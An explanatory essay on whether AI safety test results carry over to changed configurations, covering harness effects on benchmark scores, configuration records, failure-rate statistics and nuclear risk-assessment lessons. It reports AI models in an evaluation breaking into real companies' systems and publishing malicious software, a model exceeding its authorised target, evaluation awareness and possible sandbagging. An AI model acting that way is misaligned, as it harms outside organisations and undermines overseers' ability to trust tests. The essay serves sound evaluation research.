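# Extending safety assessments from tested AI systems to untested variants

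## Why a test result may not hold for a changed system

A safety assessment of an AI system uses tests and analysis to reach a conclusion about what the system can do or how it tends to behave. Developers, government institutes and outside laboratories carry out these assessments, and managers and regulators rely on them to decide whether to release a system, to whom, and with what precautions. Each assessment examines one form of the system, but the decisions usually concern other forms, such as the next version, the same model with access to the web, or a copy that a customer has trained further on its own data. Extending an assessment means arguing that its conclusion also holds for an untested form. Sometimes that argument is sound, but sometimes nobody makes it and people assume the old result still applies because the product has the same name.

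### One model, two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. That day ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that builds tests of machine reasoning, published two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, takes one action per turn and has to work out both the rules and the goal (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people need. Astra scored 62.7% with one piece of surrounding software and 99.9% with another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

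A harness is software that manages what a model receives and retains from step to step. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which supplies the information needed to play and carries forward any notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the older part of a long conversation (compaction).

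Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained how those two features affect play. OpenAI's staff, puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so every turn it had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize ran the September comparison itself and found an effect in the same direction.

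The two headline figures come from different reasoning-effort settings as well as different harnesses. Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through before it acts. ARC Prize obtained 62.7% at the "max" setting and 99.9% at the lower "high" setting. The full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
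| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort level, changing the harness adds between 36 and 81 points. ARC Prize's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, is to run each configuration once, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of at least 36 points at all six effort levels.

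ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which of Astra's scores is the real one. ARC Prize says the Standard harness compares companies like for like, and that a truly general intelligence should cope with it. OpenAI replies that it trains and sells its models with reasoning retained, so a harness that discards reasoning measures something customers do not use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can switch on. This rule settles what is fair in a contest, but it does not produce a score for the model alone, because even the simplest interface determines what information the model receives and loses. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, were the same in all twelve runs.

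Readers lost the distinction between model and harness within hours. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had printed that comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

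### Terms

A *configuration* is everything that can affect the behaviour under assessment: model weights, instructions, tools, safeguards, settings, surrounding software and permissions. One example is Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness, with no code execution or web search. ARC Prize uses the word more narrowly, for files that specify the model's name, reasoning level and token limits (a token is a short piece of text) and declare any tools. The broader sense is close to the "configured system" that *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) defines as a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, memory, data, controls and operating context. R-BED is an assessment method proposed by an independent researcher, and nobody has yet validated it empirically. Still, its premise is hard to dispute: people deploy systems rather than models alone, and a model that behaves acceptably by itself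 can exceed its authority once it has tools and receives untrusted inputs.

A *variant* is a configuration that differs from the tested one in at least one element. Astra at high effort is a variant of Astra at maximum effort. Astra was also a variant when ARC Prize tried it in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. Astra built small programs for each game, such as a maze solver, and ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. A new version is also a variant, so the September scores do not automatically apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

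Assessments measure *capabilities*, which are what a system can do when it is well set up and tries, and *propensities*, which are what it tends to do in given circumstances. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an example of each in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*: the ability to give useful instructions for building weapons, and a tendency towards gender bias when rating job applications. A result can mislead if readers mistake one for the other. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. These figures measure propensity, so they don't show what Astra could do if a user pushed it.

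OpenAI attaches a condition to Sol's 48%: the model ran without its production safeguards. A *safeguard* is a measure that prevents or limits harm, such as trained refusal, a filter on outputs or restricted access. Sol with those safeguards on is a variant, and its rate may be quite different. Safeguards also change between versions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document in which it sets out its safety tests, describes one such change, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw resistance to jailbreaks get worse. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's refusals.)

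A *harness*, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software around a model that manages its context, tools and repeated steps; the two ARC Prize harnesses are examples. *Elicitation* is testers' effort to get the best performance a model can give. OpenAI's July experiment was an example, and Chan describes an older one. After GPT-3's release, researchers discovered that performance on many tasks rose unexpectedly with chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The model had not changed, so anyone who had measured its capabilities at release had underestimated them, which is a worse error than overestimating when the capability is dangerous.

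### Three gaps

A test result can fail to apply to a changed system for three reasons, which discussions of AI testing often confuse with one another. The easiest way to separate them is to change one thing at a time.

If a system performs worse on new questions of the same general kind, while the system and the laboratory stay the same, the cause is the *input gap* between tested inputs and new ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this arises when a model has learned features of particular test items, or has trained on so many similar items that it no longer needs to adapt. The foundation believes that this happened, by accident or design, with its two earlier benchmarks. Its evidence is a fragment of reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, which used the benchmark's number codes for colours although the prompt had not mentioned them. The fragment shows that the model was familiar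 with the format, but not how much that familiarity raised its score.

The *change gap* is the gap between a tested system and a changed one when the questions and the laboratory stay the same. ARC Prize's September runs isolate it unusually well because the model and the benchmark stayed the same while the harness and the effort setting varied.

The *setting gap* is the difference between test conditions and real use, and it would remain even if nobody altered the system. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Real users also behave differently from testers. Chan notes that users jailbroke GPT-4 shortly after its release, despite extensive testing beforehand. Some models also tend to recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

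A change to a system can widen the input gap or the setting gap. Adding a browser, for example, exposes a model to web pages, which a chat test did not include, so good results on that test are weak evidence of how the model will handle web pages. A new version can also make the test itself less informative. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so the same score from the later model would be weaker evidence about its behaviour in use.

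The effect of a change may also depend on the inputs. The Decoder reported a trial with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, used a hand-crafted harness. It scored 97.1% on a game the harness builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. An assessor who saw only one of these scores would have overrated the harness or dismissed it, depending on the game. Any claim that a tool or harness adds a given number of points may likewise hold only for the inputs tested.

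### Why testing every configuration is impossible

Testing each variant before anyone uses it is practical when there are only a few. ARC Prize, for example, covered six effort levels in two harnesses, or twelve configurations. But each added option multiplies the number of configurations, so a system with ten on/off options has 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

ARC Prize's published costs for its twelve runs total about $358,500, or just under $29,900 each. At that average, 1,024 runs would cost about $30.6 million, for one benchmark and one attempt per configuration. Cheaper tests exist, but a safety assessment needs many of them. Most elements also can't simply be switched on or off, since an operator's instructions can be any text and permissions come in degrees. Chan likewise concludes that the conditions a model meets in use vary too much for exhaustive evaluation, and that we must hope for a scientific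 understanding that allows prediction without it.

Adding up the effects of options tested separately can underestimate the score of a combination. If each option had its own separate effect, eleven tests would be enough for ten options: one with everything off, and one with each option switched on alone. The assessor could then add up the effects. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Going from maximum effort to none lowered that score by 27.5 points, while keeping maximum effort and switching to the Provider Adapter raised it by 35.9. Adding both effects gives a prediction of 62.7 − 27.5 + 35.9 = 71.1% for no effort in the Provider Adapter, but ARC Prize measured 96.7%. Part of the error comes from the scale, because no score can pass 100% and differences shrink near the top. Still, the prediction was about 26 points too low, which would be a serious underestimate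 for a dangerous capability.

An assessor has to leave most configurations untested, and so needs reasons to think the existing tests cover them. Experiments on other kinds of change, such as further training, provide some of those reasons and undermine others.

### A hypothetical assistant

Suppose a company has built an assistant on a large language model. The company's assessor examined the assistant as a chat system that replies to users' messages and retains nothing between conversations, and concluded that it gives ordinary users no meaningful help in breaking into other people's computers. The product team now wants to add a browser, memory that persists between conversations, and permission to work on a task for up to three hours. The model's weights will not change.

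Someone on the team will point out that it is the same model. That is true, and it was true of Astra in both harnesses. With three additions, each present or absent, there are eight configurations, and the assessor has tested one. Before anyone relies on the old conclusion for the other seven, the assessor has to decide the following, in this order, since each answer limits what the later ones can rest on:

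1. What exactly did the tests examine, and what did the conclusion claim?
2. What did the original assessment leave out even for the chat system, a question that nuclear risk assessment has had to face with its own models?
3. How does the new assistant differ from the old one, and which differences could alter the result?
4. What have experiments found when other people made similar changes?
5. Can a test of the most capable version cover the weaker ones?
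6. If not, can a calculation carry the old result over, and how could the assessor check it?
7. Is what remains good enough to rely on, or does the assistant need a new assessment, and which later changes should force another?

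## Recording what was tested and what the result claims

The assessor has an old report on the chat assistant and a request to add three features. Before comparing the two systems, the assessor must establish which configuration was tested and how much was concluded about it.

### Why a product name is not enough

People who report a security problem in ordinary software can show exactly which program they mean. An auditor who examines a router's software, for instance, can publish its hash, a short code computed from the file. Anyone who later computes the same hash from their own copy knows they have the program the auditor examined.

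Outsiders have nothing equivalent for a hosted AI model. The customer sends a request to a model name, and the provider's servers assemble the configuration that answers it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the provider can change the weights, hidden instructions, filters or serving software without changing the name. Two customers who use the same name on the same day may also reach different configurations, because providers test changes on some accounts first and apply different rules in different countries.

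The paper models this using a public name *i* and the context *c* in which somebody uses it, including the time, region and account. The configuration that answers is *r(i; c)*. The name is stable over a set of contexts if *r(i; c)* is the same throughout the set. If it varies in a way that matters, a safety claim attached to the name is "unbound": the claim may be true of the configuration the testers used, but the name doesn't identify which one that was. A name might be stable for one account over a week but not for all accounts over a year, so a record should give the period, region and account of the tests.

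In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it the week before the update couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 can refer to more than one configuration, although many researchers treat such names as fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis checked six OpenAI names, dated and undated, using a code that OpenAI returned with each reply to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each name, from one American account with all settings held constant. Replies from the steadiest name, a dated version of GPT-4o, carried 37 different codes, while those from the undated gpt-4.1 carried 223. No single code accounted for more than 18.8% of the replies from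 any name.

The codes can't serve as a fixed reference. They are weaker evidence that the models' behaviour changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers. A new code might mean a different filter or only a different server, and the study counts codes without comparing the accompanying replies. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface, so outside assessors now have even less information.

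An outside verifier sees only the model's outputs, any data the provider attaches to them, and the public documentation. If a second laboratory fails to reproduce a result, it can't tell from this information whether the original result was wrong, its own method differed, or the provider changed the system. Similarly, an auditor who tested a model before release can't tell from this information whether the public later received the same model, and a customer who rents a model from another host can't tell whether the host compressed it or removed its guardrails.

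Ristea and Mavroudis discuss two remedies. In cryptographic attestation, the provider runs the model in a protected area of the hardware and commits to its weights and settings at the start. The hardware then signs each output with a key tied to that setup, so any change to the configuration shows up as a mismatch. This needs the provider's cooperation and equipment that doesn't yet exist at commercial scale for AI, and it fails if the provider controls the whole signing apparatus. In behavioural fingerprinting, an outsider sends the model a set of probes, stores the pattern of replies and repeats the probes later. The outsider needs no permission, but gets a probability rather than proof and has to allow for ordinary variation between servers. A provider that knows the probes could also tune a changed system to answer them as before, so Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some probes secret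 and rotating them.

Both remedies help to establish whether a system is the one that was tested, but neither shows that it is safe. If the company in the hypothetical case rents its model, the statement that "the weights will not change" is a promise from the provider, and the assessor should record it as such.

### The fields of a record

A configuration record needs an entry for each element of the configuration. Besides the weights, instructions, tools, safeguards and settings, Ristea and Mavroudis list retrieval components, hardware and request routing. Srivastava adds memory, workflow and the monitoring setup. Srivastava would also give each piece of evidence an owner, a date, a statement of uncertainty and an expiry date. The table shows an invented record for the chat assistant.

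| Field | Entry for the chat assistant | How the assessor knows |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated version rented from a provider | Provider's word |
| Instructions | System prompt, version 14 | Stored copy |
| Tools and permissions | None; text replies only | Checked in code |
| Memory and retrieval | None between conversations | Checked in code |
| Safeguards | Refusal training and provider's filter, both on | Filter checked with sample requests |
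| Settings | Default reasoning effort, replies up to 2,000 tokens | Test logs |
| Harness | Company's chat server, sends the full conversation each turn | Stored version |
| Test environment | Separate server, outgoing network access blocked | Attempted connections before and after the tests |
| Inputs and scoring | 300 requests for help with break-ins, two reviewers | Stored transcripts |
| Period, region and account | 2–6 March, one European test account | Test logs |

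The last column matters because a test plan describes what people intended to run, and they may have run something else.

Anthropic discovered such a discrepancy in July 2026, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had been testing its Claude models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the environment, had left it connected to the internet. A review of 141,006 runs found six in which a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total.

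In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and found a real company with the same name online. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database that held several hundred rows of the company's data. It continued even after identifying the system as real in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real machines in about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

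A record copied from the test plan would have wrongly listed "no internet access". The unplanned access also changed what the runs measured. A model that attacks a real company is no longer working on the intended puzzle, so its score is weak evidence of its skill at the puzzle. The runs are also ambiguous evidence of propensity, because the models had false information about where they were. Anthropic thinks an accurate prompt might have led to different behaviour.

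The record should describe the safeguards just as carefully. These models had their own safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany the public versions, so they matched neither those versions nor the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes tests. The company says the public safeguards would have blocked what happened. That may well be right, but it is a claim about a variant, and the post reports no test of it.

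### Stating the claim

After recording the configuration, the assessor can turn to the conclusion. Any useful conclusion goes beyond the cases observed, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s why the observations alone can't determine how far. If every emerald examined so far is green, that fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It fits equally well the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

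The chat assistant's results have the same problem. If it helped with none of the 300 requests, that fits both the hypothesis that it doesn't help with break-ins and the hypothesis that it doesn't help people who ask outright, in a short chat, for something they have to carry out themselves. More requests of the same kind won't distinguish between these hypotheses.

*Projectibility* is the question of whether a result supports a particular conclusion about unobserved cases. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, insists that it belongs to an inference and never to a test as such, because the same score may be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. He asks evaluators to fill in five fields twice, once for the tested cases and once for the cases they want to reach:

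- the object, meaning the exact system or workflow;
- the population, meaning a rule for which cases count;
- the conditions of operation;
- the outcome that the evaluators score;
- the period, including the version.

Wherever the entries for what was tested and what the result claims differ, the evaluator needs separate evidence that the difference is harmless. Two entries don't match just because they share a label such as "legal tasks" or "the model".

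Reynolds gives an example with invented results. A developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a model. An employment-law group at an Ontario firm is considering an application built on that model. The application searches the firm's legal database and drafts a one-page memo for a lawyer to review line by line. The firm wants to use it to assess whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. The firm tests the application on 200 real requests of each type, then repeats the test with irrelevant but similar-looking cases added to the search results. A memo is defective if a citation doesn't exist, a cited passage doesn't support the point, or a controlling case is missing.

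The firm sets its rule before looking at any results. A claim is supported if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the defect rate after review is below 3% and no citation to a non-existent source remains. It is defeated if the lower bound exceeds 3% or such a citation remains, and unresolved otherwise.

| Reviewed memos | Defective | 95% bound on the defect rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal search | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | Supported |
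| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal search | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | Defeated |
| Later model or database index | not tested | no estimate | Unresolved |

One study therefore supports one use, rules out another and leaves a third open. Pooling the two question types under normal search would give 19 defective memos in 400, or 4.75%, and would hide that the application is good enough for one type and bad at the other. On termination clauses, the supported claim and the unresolved one differ by a single additional defect. The 200 requests were too few to settle whether the application passes the harder test, so the result is no reason to think it failed. The firm observed no cases with the later model, so it has no data to pool or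 to use in bounding that model's defect rate.

These verdicts don't use the developer's benchmark score. The firm tested only one application, so the score is the same for every request and can't explain which memos failed. The firm relied on the local study instead of the benchmark for this decision, but the study doesn't confirm the benchmark score.

Combining separate results is risky even when each is sound. In another of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in an application's drafts. A fifth of the final memos could still omit a controlling case, because neither study measured omissions. In a similar real case, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieve from authoritative databases. Reynolds cites a later study by Magesh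 and colleagues, which found that two of these tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

An evaluator can still abuse this method by narrowing a failing claim until it passes. Writing down the claim and the threshold before the test limits this, but someone still has to ask whether the narrow claim is useful. A completed form also doesn't make a claim true, and *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that a documentation checklist cannot establish the connection between evidence and use. It proposes that providers supply evidence of capabilities and known limitations, and that the organisation deploying a system justify applying that evidence to its own setting.

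The assessor's old conclusion, that the assistant gives ordinary users no meaningful help in breaking into computers, now looks too broad. A claim closer to the tests would be that in March, this configuration, with its filter on, gave meaningful help in fewer than 1% of chat conversations in which users asked for it outright. That claim covers the assistant's propensity to help with plain requests, and different tests are needed to establish what a skilled and patient user could extract.

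### Showing that a system can and that it cannot

One genuine success, such as Claude breaking into a company's server, is enough to show that the tested configuration can do the task. Testers do have to rule out a scoring error or a lucky guess, and should reproduce the result if they can.

Showing that a system cannot do something is much harder than showing that it can, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used poor prompts or the wrong tools, or stopped too early. Kaur (2026) puts this in terms of odds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a test procedure would wrongly report a dangerous output 5% of the time, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 20. A clean result hardly changes the odds when the output is rare, because a capable system would probably have produced a clean result too.

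A claim that a system *will not* do something, or will do it only rarely, lies in between, because testers can estimate a rate. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%, or about 1% using the statisticians' shortcut 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, 300 trials would all be free of failures less than 5% of the time. The bound doesn't mean that the rate is zero or 1%.

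The number of trials needed grows quickly as the tolerable failure rate falls. The table gives Kaur's sample sizes and the chance that a system with the stated failure rate would complete a 520-prompt test without failing. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% | Chance of passing 520 trials anyway |
|---|---|---|
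| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur views benchmarks more favourably than many critics do. A test that finds no failures is strong evidence about common failures. If 520 prompts produce none, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. The same result is weak evidence about rare failures, since it shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3 towards a rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%. Comparing two versions takes even more data. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts for each version.

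These figures assume independent trials, and testers often have fewer of those than they think. Benchmark writers tend to produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. If 300 prompts come from 12 templates, with 25 prompts each and a modest correlation of 0.1 between results within a template, they provide roughly as much information as 88 independent prompts. An expert who adapts each of a hundred prompts to the previous reply has run one trial, because the attempts depend on each other.

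A reported rate of harm also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur points to the published report on Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response that the evaluators judged harmful. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. A reader therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is relevant because users receive individual responses, and can only calculate the rate per prompt.

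None of these numbers applies to a variant. The *p* in the formula depends on the model, how testers prompt it, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of these gives a new *p* with no trials behind it, so its 95% upper bound is 100%. Kaur similarly argues that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate under another unless something links the two. Analysts can sometimes reweight old results for a new mix of uses, but this also requires a linking assumption.

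In the invented case, 300 independent trials with no failures would put an upper bound of about 1% on the chat assistant's failure rate for requests like those in the test. If users made 100,000 such requests a month, that would allow up to about 1,000 failures a month. The trials provide no bound for the assistant with a browser without an argument connecting the two systems.

### Declaring the assumptions

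Every such argument rests on assumptions, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to write them down. The authors, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, identify three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous capability:

- The evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways in which the system could cause harm.
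- A system that fails the test task would also fail the real, dangerous one. If there is another route to the harm that doesn't require the tested skill, failing the test proves little.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

A claim about a future model requires the developer to assume more, for example that warning signs will appear early enough for somebody to notice them before a dangerous capability arrives.

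Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the three assumptions when the danger is misuse by people. Evaluators can consult experts who know how attackers work, and can give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a copy of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the assumptions when the danger is a system acting on its own, because the system might find a way to cause harm that no human has considered, or deliberately do badly on the test. They propose that developers publish their assumptions and justifications, that outside experts review them, and that regulators halt development of a high-risk system if the justifications are inadequate.

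Some of these assumptions can't be tested even in principle. No test can show that a list of threats is complete, because there may be threats nobody has identified. Tests also can't distinguish a model that hides an ability perfectly from one that lacks it. If regulators halted every project that relies on such an assumption, they would in effect ban the most advanced systems and give developers a strong reason to overstate their confidence.

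Barnett and Thiergart would accept much of this. They want evaluations to continue even when nobody can justify the assumptions, but they don't want anyone to infer safety from those evaluations. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* offers a more flexible standard, in which the evidence required depends on how severe an error would be, whether people could reverse it and what the alternatives are. That seems more workable for most products. But the two standards are similar where the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, because an untestable assumption is then a serious reason not to proceed.

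Stating an assumption is useful even if nobody can test it, because people can check whether a proposed change contradicts it. The chat assistant's assessment relied on the unstated assumption that the user would have to carry out any break-in personally, since the assistant could only write text. That assumption is false once the assistant has a browser and three hours to work.

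## Finding what the original assessment left out: nuclear risk assessment and digital components

The chat assistant's assessor has already found one unstated assumption, and the old report may rest on others. Comparing the old assistant with the new one won't reveal all of them, because a comparison shows only differences, and the assessor could overlook the same thing in both systems. The assessor therefore needs to search the old assessment for gaps before extending it. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for half a century. They have a systematic method for listing what might go wrong at a plant, but have had a lot of trouble fitting computers into it.

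### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists possible accident sequences and estimates how often each would occur and what it would cause. The steps are easiest to follow in an example with a simple plant and invented numbers.

1. **List the initiating events.** These are the disturbances that could start an accident. Suppose the pumps that normally supply cooling water stop about once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per year.
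2. **Draw an event tree.** The analyst starts from the initiating event and asks which protective systems should respond, in order. Each answer splits the tree into a branch where the system works and one where it fails. McCrory (2018), in *Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems*, draws about the simplest possible tree, with an initiating event, a system, a backup and the outcomes. The invented plant has only an emergency water supply, so its tree has two branches.
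3. **Draw a fault tree for each system.** The analyst now works backwards from "the emergency supply fails" to the failures that could cause it. An OR gate means that any one of several failures is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. Here the supply fails if its tank is empty, or if both of the control channels that can start it fail.
4. **Calculate the frequencies.** The tree gives the combinations of failures that would disable the system, which engineers call cut sets. This one has two: the empty tank, and the two channels together. If an empty tank is too unlikely to matter and each channel fails once in a thousand attempts, independently of the other, both fail once in a million. The accident frequency is then 0.1 × 0.000001, or once in ten million years.
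5. **Estimate the consequences.** Further analysis covers damage to the fuel, the release of radioactive material and the harm to people nearby.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s benchmark for reactor core damage is less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The invented plant's estimated frequency is a thousand times lower, but that estimate includes only the accident sequences the analyst thought of. A part the analyst leaves out adds nothing to the total, just as if it could never fail.

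### From WASH-1400 to Three Mile Island

Before 1975, American regulators argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident, so the consequences outside the plant would be practically zero. In 1966, experts recognised that a core meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were possible but very improbable, so they needed to estimate how likely they were. When that work began, one technical adviser wondered whether anybody should dare to start before knowing how to do it.

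In 1975 the NRC published the result, the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used the results to estimate the risk from about 100 reactors. Most of those reactors were therefore untested variants, and some came from manufacturers whose designs the team had not analysed.

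The study's numbers drew intense criticism, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in 1978 that event trees and fault trees were sound methods and that regulators should use them more, but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped treating the estimate of overall risk as reliable, though it did not reject the method.

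Two months later, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The main feedwater pumps had stopped, a relief valve had stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments had cut back the emergency cooling water. Regulators had focused on catastrophic failures such as the rupture of a very large pipe. WASH-1400 had found that apparently minor events contributed more to the risk, and this accident resulted from several such events.

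The accident suggests that the study was better at ranking dangers than at measuring them, though one accident can't confirm a probability. Rasmussen's team had not analysed that manufacturer's reactors, so nobody had predicted this sequence. The method also made operators write down implicit assumptions so that other people could challenge them, and PRA later became a foundation of nuclear regulation.

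### Two different errors

A probabilistic risk assessment can be wrong about digital equipment in two ways. The analyst may leave out digital parts that the plant already has, or the analyst may correctly describe a plant without such parts and the owner may install them later and keep using the old assessment. Engineers in other industries have met the second error in accidents that followed the reuse of software or designs. An assessment with omissions needs correcting even if the plant never changes, whereas preventing the second error requires a rule that someone revise the assessment when the plant changes.

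Evidence for the first error comes from Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*. Both work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory. They write that traditional PRAs cover pumps, valves and operators' actions but typically neglect failures in digital instrumentation and control, the computers and networks that read a plant's sensors and operate its equipment. The neglected causes of failure include design errors, software flaws and cyberattacks. Williams and Clark know the field well, but their statement is general and doesn't identify a plant whose assessment left out equipment the plant had.

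Modernising plants risk the second error. Almost all operating American reactors started up before 1997, and most have designs from the 1960s and 1970s. Their owners are replacing analogue controls with digital ones as they extend the plants' lives to 60 years. In *Nuclear Power Plant Cyber Security Discrete Dynamic Event Tree Analysis*, Wheeler, Denman and colleagues (2017) warn that nobody has adapted the traditional risk tools to the failures that digital controls introduce.

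How much each error contributes to the problem depends on what a plant contained when analysts assessed it. After the SolarWinds hacking campaign came to light in 2020, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thought it highly unlikely that attackers could directly cause a severe accident at an American plant, because the controls of the most important safety systems were still primarily analogue. If so, an old PRA that included no computers in those systems described them correctly, and would become wrong only when somebody replaced the controls with digital ones.

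The best-known network failure at an American nuclear plant happened in August 2006 at Browns Ferry in Alabama, in the plant's third reactor, which dates from the 1970s. Excess network traffic, called a broadcast storm, caused the digital controllers of the recirculation pumps' variable-speed drives to stop responding. Both pumps stopped, and the operators shut down the reactor. The networked drives were added later, so the case shows how new digital parts can bring a new kind of failure. It doesn't show whether the plant's PRA included the drives, so it isn't proof of either error.

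Joe Weiss, a nuclear engineer who specialises in control systems, writes in Control Global's *Nuclear plant cyber security has a ways to go* (2008) that the NRC became involved because the operators chose to shut down the reactor, not because of the broadcast storm. If they had kept it running, the grid would still have lost more than 700 megawatts, but nobody would have had to notify the NRC. He adds that other digital incidents have gone undocumented because they didn't lead to a shutdown or another reportable event. Anyone who estimates failure rates from official reports will therefore miss some failures.

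Some writers also cite a "Sandia Christmas Study" as an assessment that omitted digital components, but web searches have found no document or description of it.

### Why digital parts are hard to include

Analysts can leave out digital parts through carelessness, but also because they have lacked an agreed way to include them. The NRC's *Summary Report of the External Review Panel Meeting* describes a May 2007 meeting at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where six specialists discussed whether established methods such as fault trees could model digital systems. The organisers wanted a range of views rather than a consensus, so the report attributes most comments to individuals, identified by letter. The panel did agree that engineers had generated a lot of data on digital failures, but that most of it was not public.

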